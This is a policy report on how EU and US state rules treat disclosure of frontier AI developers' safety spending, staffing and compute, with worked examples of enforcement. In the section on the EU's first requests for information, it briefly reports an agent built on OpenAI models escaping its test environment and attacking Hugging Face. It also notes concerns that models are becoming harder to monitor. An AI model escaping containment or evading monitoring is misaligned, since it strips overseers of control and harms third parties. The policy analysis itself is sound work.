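# Requirements and proposals for disclosing AI developers' safety investment

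## What safety investment is and how a rule can ask about it

Safety investment is the money, staff time and computing power that a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) puts into work meant to make its models less likely to cause serious harm. Developers publish a good deal about what their models can do, somewhat less about how they test them for danger, and almost nothing about what the testing and the research behind it cost. Some governments now require developers to write plans for handling severe risks, and some researchers, some investors and at least one developer want safety investment figures disclosed as well.

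This report concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), names five as the largest: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Each law sets its own threshold for which developers it covers, rather than naming them. The threshold is often an amount of compute, meaning the computing power used to train, test and run models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts training compute in *Measuring Training Compute* as a useful proxy for a model's capabilities until better measures mature, but says that developers need clear standards for measuring and reporting it.

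Safety work covers research and operations, including alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), evaluation (testing for dangerous abilities or behaviour) and safeguards such as filters that catch misuse. It is hard to separate from ordinary product research, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and easier to sell. Every figure for safety investment therefore depends on a decision about how to classify doubtful cases. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, addressed a similar problem when they tried to define the work that makes models more capable. They concluded that no classification could track perfectly which activities end up improving capabilities, and chose to count doubtful cases as capabilities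 work.

### Money, staff and compute

Companies already have most of the raw numbers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI takes over AI research and development (R&D). Several count resources that a safety report would also count. The paper rates each metric on how easily a company could collect it and how sensitive the result would be.

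Spending data is the easiest to collect. Companies track R&D spending for budgets and tax, and separating compute costs from labour costs is routine accounting. To report a safety figure, they must also separate safety work from everything else, and tax definitions of R&D do not make that distinction.

Chan and colleagues consider a headcount by team fairly feasible because personnel departments hold records by role. A headcount misses people who divide their week between safety and other projects. Time-tracking software could measure their safety work by sorting what each researcher does on screen into categories, though with some loss of privacy.

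Compute is the most revealing of the three resources and the one companies guard most closely. Developers track it carefully because it is expensive and they must reserve hardware months ahead. Sorting compute jobs by purpose is difficult because one cluster may run training, evaluations, experiments and the company's own coding agents. Chan and colleagues rate a compute breakdown as highly sensitive because competitors can learn from it how much compute a developer has and how productively it does research.

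The three measures can give different pictures of the same company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), safety research often needs less compute than training a very large model, and some of it depends more on human expertise than on chips. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* attributes this caveat to Anthropic itself. A developer with a large interpretability team could therefore appear to invest heavily in safety when measured by headcount but little when measured by compute.

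### Amounts and shares

Safety investment can be stated as an amount of dollars, hours or chips, or as a safety share, which is that amount divided by a stated total. In a fast-growing company, the amount can rise while the share falls.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, models an AI company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, in shares x, s and i that sum to 1. Total compute at time t is K(t) = e^(Gt), where G is the growth rate, so safety research gets s × K(t). In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months. If the safety share stays at 5 per cent, safety compute doubles in six months and reaches eight times its original amount in eighteen. If the amount of safety compute stays constant instead, its share falls from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent over the same eighteen months.

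Growth at that pace is realistic. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's compute and infrastructure spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A developer whose total spending quadruples in a year could truthfully announce that it had doubled its safety spending, even though safety's share of the total had halved.

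A safety share is also hard to interpret without knowing what total it is a share of. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented breakdown of a developer's compute: 64 per cent for capabilities R&D, 19 per cent for serving customers, 7 per cent idle, 4 per cent for classifiers that check for misuse, 4 per cent for R&D with little effect on capabilities, and 2 per cent for customer traffic that feeds back into training. The same allocation can produce several different safety shares. If the classifiers and the non-capabilities R&D both count as safety work, the share is 8 per cent of all compute. If only the non-capabilities R&D counts, the share is 4 per cent of all compute, or about 6 per cent of R&D compute. If the classifiers are then added to both the safety work and the R&D total, the share is about 11 per cent.

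Secondary reports can also misstate the total that a percentage refers to. Anthropic's published figure of about 6 per cent is a share of the compute it uses for AI R&D, but Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gave it as a share of the company's "computing resources", which would include the chips that serve customers. Even "all compute" needs a definition because, as Epoch AI points out, some developers rent much of their capacity from other companies.

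### Four kinds of rule

A rule can approach safety investment in four ways:

- Provide adequate resources: the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a duty of this kind.
- Describe the safety work: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, makes large frontier developers describe how they manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.
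- Report the amount: Dean and Larsen suggest that developers publish an audited breakdown of their compute, for example every two weeks.
- Spend at least a minimum: the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a minimum share of compute for transparent safety research.

These duties differ in what counts as a breach. Under a duty to provide adequate resources (an adequacy duty), someone has to judge how much is enough, but the developer need not publish any number. A developer breaches a duty to describe if it publishes nothing or publishes something false, so one with a tiny safety team can comply in full by describing that team's work accurately. Requiring more description does not by itself change this. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for instance, would go beyond California and New York law with regular reports on a developer's overall risk posture and reviews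 by independent evaluators, which would tell readers more about the risks but not necessarily what the developer spends.

Spending disclosure, a duty to report the amount spent on safety, requires agreed definitions of safety work and of total spending. A developer can report a low figure and still comply. A minimum safety share requires the same definitions and reporting, since nobody can enforce a percentage without knowing both amounts, but it also bars developers from spending less than the minimum. Proposals for a minimum range from OpenAI's voluntary 20 per cent pledge of 2023 to the call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI R&D budgets. IFP, a United States think tank, has proposed a related measure that would apply only once automated AI research crosses a risk threshold. Incentives would then move compute and talent out of the dangerous activities and into either safety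 research or the wider use of existing AI.

### The public, regulators and investors

Publishing safety investment figures lets journalists, researchers and rival companies compare developers, while a confidential report to a regulator can include more detail. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for facts about a planned training run, such as its expected compute, which companies could publish or share only with trusted actors such as their home governments. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting on the distribution of compute and the make-up of R&D spending, perhaps releasing only industry-wide totals.

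The remaining audience is investors, whose claim to the information rests on securities law. That law protects people who buy shares, and its test is whether a fact is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A safety budget might pass that test for one company and fail it for another, however important it is to everyone else. This route is attractive because companies can be held liable for false statements. Dean and Larsen would first put the compute breakdown in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, which is the developer's written plan for severe risks. They would then move it to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation, where a false figure would carry a real penalty.

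### The case for disclosure

The plainest argument for disclosure is that outsiders cannot see how developers divide their resources. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to give a columnist staff numbers, so a London firm, Glass.ai, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees, or roughly 3 per cent. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low but again gave no figures. They may well be right, since Glass.ai probably missed some staff and Anthropic said that safety work runs through all its key teams. But the search also included fellows on temporary contracts and people who hunt for bugs in return for rewards, so the estimate could be too high or too low, and only the companies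 can settle which.

Counting research papers does not avoid the problem. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* addresses that question using public sources, but a commenter objected that the labs publish little of their work on frontier language models. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of unrelated science, which may make its safety share look smaller than it is.

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from the AI developer Anthropic, argues that the public "needs more information" while the world considers slowing AI development, and that figures on compute help the public, third parties and governments see what is happening inside the labs. At present, people who want information disclosed have to justify their requests. In a comment in *total research transparency would be nice*, an evaluator complains that groups such as METR, which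 tests frontier models, have to justify in advance each piece of information they would like to make public. Under a standing duty to disclose, developers would instead have to justify withholding any information the duty covered.

Competition is another argument for disclosure. Safety research uses chips that could serve paying customers or help build the next model, and Gan cites a decade of formal work on why developers in a race may neglect it. Gan's equations, which assume that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute behind it, also allow a rough estimate of what a developer could gain by secretly cutting safety research. If a developer with 50 per cent of its compute in capability research and 5 per cent in safety moved all 5 points to capability research, that research would speed up by a factor of √(55/50), or about 5 per cent, and an eighteen-month project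 would end only about three and a half weeks early. With 20 per cent in safety, the same move would save nearly three months. If the assumptions are roughly right, the developers that invest most in safety have the most to gain from secretly cutting it, so disclosure matters more as safety shares rise.

Promises raise the same difficulty, because an outsider can check a pledge to spend a fifth of a resource only by knowing both the amount spent and the total. Dean and Larsen expect a disclosure requirement to work partly inside the company, because a chief executive and board who must sign a figure will want to be sure it is true. They also want an outside auditor, because there would still be ways to cheat, such as deception by executives or conspiracies the leadership doesn't know about.

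### Spending as an input

The basic objection is that spending is an input and does not show that a model is safe. Chan and colleagues write that a company's capacity for human oversight of AI research, in expertise, labour and monitoring tools, "does not directly translate into oversight achieved", because the company may skip the reviews to save money or through negligence. Investment in safety work in general can also differ from results. A team can spend a year on a method that fails, or it can find a method that needs less compute, so that its compute use falls while its models get safer.

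People who hold this view would rather ask about the models and the practices around them. Anthropic publishes a compute share, but has said that "transparency alone is insufficient", that governments should be able to verify safety claims, and that developers should test their models and submit them to independent evaluation. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, favours heavy investment in risk research, but suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their safety frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* starts from the need for evidence that the models a company uses internally are safe, and groups the disclosures it recommends under capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

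Research that measured how much safety a given budget buys might close the gap, but Gan's model does not measure this. In one of its scenarios, extra safety compute taken from customers and used early cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. However, the model assumes that safety compute builds knowledge and that knowledge lowers the danger, and Gan describes the results as conditional on risk judgments, so they are not evidence that spending works.

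The objection is therefore strong against treating a spending figure as a safety score, but much weaker against using it to check whether a developer has kept a promise or let safety work fall behind as the company grew. Testing the finished model does not answer those questions, because they are about inputs.

Existing rules, requests and proposals combine the kind of duty, the recipient and the legal force in different ways:

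| Case | Kind of rule | Main recipient | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Provide adequate resources | Regulator | Voluntary to sign; supports compliance with binding law |
| California, New York and Illinois legislation | Describe the safety work | Public and state authorities | Binding where in force |
| OECD questionnaire | Describe the safety work | Public | Voluntary |
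| Anthropic's compute figures | Report the amount, as a share | Public | Voluntary |
| Securities law | Report what is material | Investors | Binding |
| Shareholder proposals, investor requests and ratings | Describe the work or report the amount | Investors and public | Generally not binding |
| Minimum safety share | Spend at least a minimum | Varies by proposal | Proposals and voluntary pledges |
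| Health insurance, utilities and environmental law | Report the amount; for health insurers, also spend a minimum | Regulators, public and investors | Binding, with scope set by each law |

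## The European Union: a duty to provide adequate resources

The European Union (EU) regulates frontier developers under its AI Act as "providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Systemic risks are dangers that are specific to the most capable models and could affect the EU market on a large scale, for instance by harming public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model carries such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations).

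The EU AI Act's *Article 55*, which has applied since 2 August 2025, gives these developers four duties. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not mention staff, budgets or compute, so compliance depends on how well a developer does this work rather than on the resources it devotes to it.

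The duty to provide adequate resources appears in a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Article 55 lets developers rely on an approved code to show that they comply, until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (a technical standard written at the Commission's request). Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" that a developer has met its obligations.

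### The measure on resources

Commitment 8 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers responsibility for systemic risk. Each signatory must decide who oversees this risk, who manages it, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that the whole process is adequate. Measure 8.2 requires the signatory's management bodies, such as its board, to oversee the allocation of resources to these people. The resources must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models" and must include staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and compute.

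The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Whether a developer's resources are adequate therefore depends on how dangerous its own models are. A company whose model could help someone make a biological weapon must provide more resources than a company whose model could not, whatever their total budgets. A developer also has a weak defence under this definition if it argues only that its competitors spend equally little.

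Measure 8.2 covers only some safety work. It applies to the people responsible for managing systemic risk, who clearly include a chief risk officer's staff and the internal auditors. An interpretability team doing long-term research might fall outside it, unless the company has given the team one of the listed responsibilities. An exact figure for the resources under Measure 8.2 could therefore still differ a good deal from the developer's safety investment.

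The neighbouring measures are easier to check than Measure 8.2. Under Measure 8.1, a signatory is presumed to comply if, among other things, a board committee oversees systemic risk and an executive with no responsibility for research or products monitors it. Measure 8.3 lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. Measure 8.2 has no such presumption or list.

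The Code comes closest to a numerical requirement in its appendix on model evaluations. Evaluation teams must have adequate staffing, engineering support and compute budgets, including enough compute for long, parallel and repeated test runs. They must also have enough time to design, run and analyse their tests, and the appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example that suits most risks and methods. It describes suitable qualifications, such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field, but sets no minimum number of people or amount of compute. Commitment 9 separately requires resources for handling serious incidents, in proportion to the incident's severity and the model's part in it.

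### What a signatory must write down

Signatories produce documents for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and in some cases for the public. Resources appear in them to different degrees:

| Document | Content that bears on resources | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | How the developer allocates responsibility for systemic risk, with a high-level description of its risk processes | AI Office |
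| Model report | The access and other resources given to internal evaluation teams and external evaluators | AI Office |
| Internal records | Processes and key decisions in risk management, which could include decisions on budgets | AI Office, on request |
| Public summaries | Nothing specific to resources | Public, where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk |

The most direct duty concerns the model report, where Measure 7.3 requires only "a description" of the resources given to evaluators. A developer could meet it by writing that eight evaluators spent five weeks testing for biological risks and stating how many chip-hours they used, or by writing that the team had adequate staff and compute. External evaluators may send their part of the information straight to the AI Office, so the Office can learn of a shortage from the people who worked under it. Signatories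 must normally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, so the Office could track resources over time if the descriptions contained figures.

The European Commission's chapter has provisions on responsibilities, evaluation teams, frameworks, model reports, incidents, record-keeping and publication, but none requires a developer to state how much money, how many people or how much compute it gives to safety work, or what share of a total that represents. A developer must reassess its safety framework at least once a year after a model goes on sale and judge whether its processes are still appropriate to the risks, but it can make that judgment without working out a safety budget.

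The public receives less than the AI Office. Signatories may remove sensitive commercial information from their summaries, and the summary of a model report only has to give a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the mitigations. Anthropic published its safety share voluntarily, not under the Code.

### How the drafts treated resources

The duty goes back to the first of the code's three drafts. According to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, these came out on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. Mondaq's *First Draft Released of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* summarises the November text as requiring adequate resources for managing systemic risks, which is close to the final duty.

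The means of measuring compliance changed more. The March draft kept objectives, commitments and measures but dropped the key performance indicators that had been a separate element of the December draft, according to techUK (2025), a British technology trade association. With indicators, signatories would have known in advance how the AI Office might judge whether they had kept a commitment. The change affected the whole Code, so it does not prove that the drafters ever planned an indicator for safety budgets, but it removed the most natural place for one.

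The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* aimed at a "future-proof" text that would suit the next generation of models, which gave the drafters a reason to prefer general wording. Developers are growing so fast that a fixed headcount or budget written in 2025 would soon have been out of date, though a percentage would have lasted longer.

### The Commission's powers

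The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. Its most useful power for finding out about resources is the request for information. Under *Article 91*, it may ask a developer for the documents the developer has drawn up under the Act and for "any additional information" necessary to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline, and the developer must supply the information.

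The Commission could therefore use Article 91 to apply the adequacy duty by requiring a confidential spending report from a particular developer, without any new law. The main limit is that the information requested must be "necessary". Figures on the team that tested a model for cyberattack abilities are directly relevant to Article 55. The Commission would find it harder to justify requesting the share of a whole company's resources that goes to safety, because that figure might include research unrelated to any model on sale.

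The Commission can also evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure that hosts it. Independent experts may carry out the evaluation. An evaluation would not show how many staff a developer has, but it could uncover a dangerous ability that the developer's own tests missed. The Commission would then have good reason to ask how many people ran those tests and how long they had.

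Ordering a developer to hire more people looks difficult under *Article 93*. The article lets the European Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which set more general duties for providers, but that clause does not mention Article 55. The Commission can request mitigation of a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate, but that would be a drastic response to understaffing. A developer could offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission could make them binding if they amounted to mitigation measures. Hiring extra evaluators might qualify, though the text leaves this unclear.

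The European Commission's remaining tool is fines. *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission may fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaches the Act. It may also fine one that ignores a request for information or answers it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly. A developer could therefore be fined under the Act for giving an incorrect staffing figure in reply to a request, but not for publishing one in a blog post.

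Measure 8.2 belongs to a voluntary code, so the Commission cannot fine a developer merely for failing to meet it. The Commission would have to show that inadequate resources led to a breach of Article 55, for example because the developer released a model without proper evaluation. It must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount of a fine. Before it decides, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

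### The first requests

The Commission used these powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026 and reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and post-release monitoring. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data summaries.

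The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, announced the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a few weeks after a series of security incidents at AI developers. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that in one of them, an agent built on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

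Mätzler reports that the letters were headed "Simple request for information", but as Article 91 is worded, the recipients had to answer. Requests to providers of general-purpose models rest on that article, under which the provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to do so. By contrast, Mondaq explains that for some AI systems that the AI Office supervises, a company need not answer a simple request, though it risks a fine if it answers falsely. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen said before the powers began that requests for information would become mandatory in August.

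In the autumn, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The reported questions do not cover safety budgets or headcounts, but a developer could hardly give a full account of changed practices without mentioning the people who carry them out.

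### How the AI Office could test adequacy

Suppose that the AI Office doubts whether a signatory tested a new model properly. It could send a request under Article 91 with the duty to evaluate models as its legal basis and ask for:

- the number of full-time staff who evaluated the model for each systemic risk, and their qualifications;
- the business days they had between receiving the model and its release;
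- the compute they asked for and the compute they received;
- the tests they planned but did not finish, with the reasons;
- the same information for the previous model;
- records of the board's oversight of these resources.

A developer might answer that ten evaluators tested its previous model for 25 business days and its new one for 12. The total effort would then have fallen from 250 person-days to 120. The Code specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. If the effort were divided equally among them, each risk would have received about 62 person-days for the previous model and 30 for the new one.

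None of this proves a breach. Twelve days is well short of the 20 in the appendix, but the appendix gives that figure as an example, and only for most risks and methods. The developer could reply that it automated many of its tests, or that it reused earlier results, which the Code permits where they are still appropriate. No rule sets the number of evaluators a model needs, and better tools might explain the fall in person-days.

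The list of unfinished tests would be more damaging. If the developer had planned 40 tests and cancelled 12 because the team ran out of compute, the Office could judge the developer against its own plan without needing an industry benchmark. The Office would still have to show that the cancelled tests mattered. Cancelling the only test of whether the model can escape its test environment would matter more than cancelling a duplicate test of a harmless ability.

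The Office could also send the same questions to every large developer. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk duties, few enough for the Office to compare their answers in detail. It could then see, for example, if one developer gave its evaluators a third of the time that the others did. The comparison would stay confidential, and if the whole industry underinvested, the typical developer would still look adequate. The Code partly guards against this because it often calls for signatories to match the state of the art, which it defines as going beyond best practice among developers.

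A failure of oversight would be easier to establish than a shortage of resources. Measure 8.2 requires management bodies to oversee how resources are allocated, so a signatory whose board never considered the allocation has failed the measure even if its teams had plenty of money. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, which staff may use to report such failures. An evaluator who lost half the planned testing time, for example, would know things that the model report might leave out.

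A serious incident does not by itself establish that a developer's safety resources were inadequate. If an agent breaks out of a test environment, a safeguard has failed, but even a well-staffed team can misconfigure a test. An incident gives the Office a reason to ask about resources, and it would need the answers to judge whether a shortage contributed.

### Signatories and the argument over flexibility

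Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic committed to signing the Code by the end of July 2025, and Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Meta is therefore not bound by Measure 8.2, but Article 55 still applies to it. The Commission could ask Meta the same questions about staffing, and Meta would have to show by other means that its evaluations and mitigations were adequate.

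Industry groups argued during the drafting for a flexible code. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that complex and inflexible provisions would use up "finite risk management resources" without clear benefit. Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code* warned that overreach could put signatories at a disadvantage. This is a problem for the code because it is voluntary, and a company can avoid the extra burden by not signing. Developers have made a similar case since enforcement began. Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic favour fast-moving industry practices developed alongside government oversight.

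The Code's recitals support part of this argument. They say that a developer which achieves equal or better safety more efficiently deserves recognition for advancing the state of the art. A rule that equated adequacy with high spending would penalise such a developer. Companies also build different models with different risks, so a single required headcount would be too low for some and pointless for others.

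Critics reply that flexibility leaves outsiders dependent on the companies' word. CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, complained that the third draft moved away from the transparency the Act had promised. An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, which Uuk summarises, argues that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, so the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations, including claims about compute use. In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen sees a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure will release products they have not tested enough.

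The need for flexibility is a strong argument against requiring a fixed budget but a much weaker one against requiring disclosure, because a developer could still choose its own staffing and then report it to the AI Office. Reporting on evaluation teams should take only modest extra work, since the Code already requires signatories to identify and equip them.

The regulator also needs staff for verification. The drafting chairs set no headcount for developers, but they suggested 100 people for the Commission's AI safety unit and 200 across the team implementing the Act. Agence Europe later reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Those 40 people would have to judge whether companies with far larger evaluation budgets had spent enough, while also handling incidents and model reports and running their own evaluations.

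## California, New York and Illinois: safety plans instead of spending figures

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers mainly through documents that the developers write themselves. Each state requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Unlike the EU code, the states' rules on frameworks do not require developers to provide adequate resources, so an official who suspects that a safety team is too small must look for a broken promise or a false statement.

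### Who must publish what

The three laws share most of their definitions, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as a common state-level model. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A large frontier developer also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including those of its affiliates. The laws concern "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

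California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, mitigations, use of outside evaluators, security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. With each new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

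New York adopted most of this wording when it amended its AI safety law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles the ten topics, which is slightly stricter than California's phrasing. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will supervise developers, and large developers must file a statement with it covering their owners, addresses and contacts.

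The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither California nor New York has a comparable requirement.

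| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Published | Framework; report on each new model | Framework; report on each new model | Framework; report on each new model; audit summary and redacted audit report |
| Sent to the state | Internal-use risk summaries; incidents within 15 days | Internal-use risk summaries; incidents within 72 hours; ownership statement | Internal-use risk summaries; incidents within 72 hours; ownership statement; redacted audit report |
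| Maximum civil penalty for breaches of the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

In all three states, the attorney general sues for these penalties. Each state also sets a shorter reporting deadline of 24 hours for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

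### The words closest to resources

California's law requires figures on money and workforce for CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, but not for the private safety work that the rest of the law concerns. The cluster's planners must report what it would cost to build and run, who might pay for it and what technology workforce the state has. The word "resources" appears in a passage on CalCompute, "well-resourced" appears in a clause about which companies the law should cover in future, and "budget" refers only to the state budget act that must fund CalCompute.

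The framework's ninth topic, "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", comes closest to requiring a developer to describe its resources. A developer could write about staffing under this heading, or it could describe only a committee and a sign-off procedure. The fourth topic includes the "adequacy of mitigations", but this refers to whether the protections are good enough, not whether the team that builds them is large enough. The Legislature also wrote in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This statement of intent resembles the EU standard but creates no duty.

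New York's law covers the same two topics. Its references to costs concern the new office, whose running expenses the large developers must share. Unlike California's regulator, the office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it finds that doing so would help safety and transparency. It also decides what information the ownership statement must contain.

New York could therefore try to require spending disclosure by regulation, without a new statute. Developers would probably object that the examples in the rulemaking clause, such as information after incidents and the submission of frameworks, are unrelated to budgets. The office could answer that the list is expressly not exhaustive. It would still have to explain how a spending figure helps safety, which is harder to show for a total budget than for spending on, for example, the staff who test a particular model.

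In Illinois, the required audit could reveal something about the resources a developer devotes to safety. The auditor must give a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the rules. An executive without staff or a budget has little power, so an auditor could reasonably ask about both. The developer must grant access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The public would see less, because the developer publishes only a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report. The provisions on frameworks and audits set no minimum budget, so a careful auditor might describe the resources without judging whether they are adequate.

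### What a framework reveals about investment

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to having a dedicated team test every new model for biological and cyber risks before release, and to letting the team's head ask the chief executive for a delay. A reader can infer that the team exists and that the company plans to test each model, since a false statement about either could lead to a penalty. The head's access to the chief executive is also some evidence of the team's standing in the company.

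Readers can't tell how large the team is, because the same sentence would be true of 8 testers or 80. They also can't tell whether the team has grown as fast as the company, how much time it has for each model, or how much compute it gets. As with the EU's Measure 8.2, long-term research may fall outside the rule, because the ten topics concern how the developer manages catastrophic risk from its own models.

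Transparency reports can give a rough minimum for a developer's safety spending on one model. If a report describes tests in three areas of risk and names two outside evaluators, the developer must have paid for at least that much work. But the reports don't show the developer's total safety spending or what share of its overall spending goes to safety. The length of a safety framework is an even weaker guide, because a company with a small safety team can hire lawyers to write a long one.

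Changes to a framework may be more informative. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it changes a promise to test "every new model" to one to test "models that we judge to be high-risk", readers can see that it has promised less testing, even if they never learn what the testing cost.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that developers should have to give more detail about their tests, evaluations and mitigations. Such a rule would raise the minimum safety investment that a reader can infer.

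### Promises about resources

A developer that commits resources to safety in its published framework can become legally bound to provide them, even though the statute itself doesn't require it to. In California and New York, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" is liable for a civil penalty. Illinois also requires developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a developer committed in its framework to devote at least 10 per cent of its research compute to safety work each quarter, it would break the law by devoting only 7 per cent. OpenAI made its 20 per cent pledge in 2023, before any of these laws existed. If it made the same pledge in a framework today and fell short, California's attorney general would have grounds to sue.

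The attorney general would need the company's compute records to win. A developer whose framework didn't define "safety work" could also count doubtful projects and claim it had kept its promise. A narrower promise, such as four weeks of testing by at least ten full-time evaluators before each release, would be much easier to enforce.

The developer can also withdraw a resource promise made in its framework. It must publish and justify a material change within 30 days of making it, but this duty does not prevent the change. The promise therefore protects the public more against secret cuts than against disclosed ones.

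The penalties are small too. For a developer that only just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, compared with an EU maximum of at least 3 per cent. For a company that spends billions of dollars on compute every quarter, the sum is negligible unless a court counts many violations. SB 53 does not specify whether a three-month shortfall is one violation or several. Such a company may well worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

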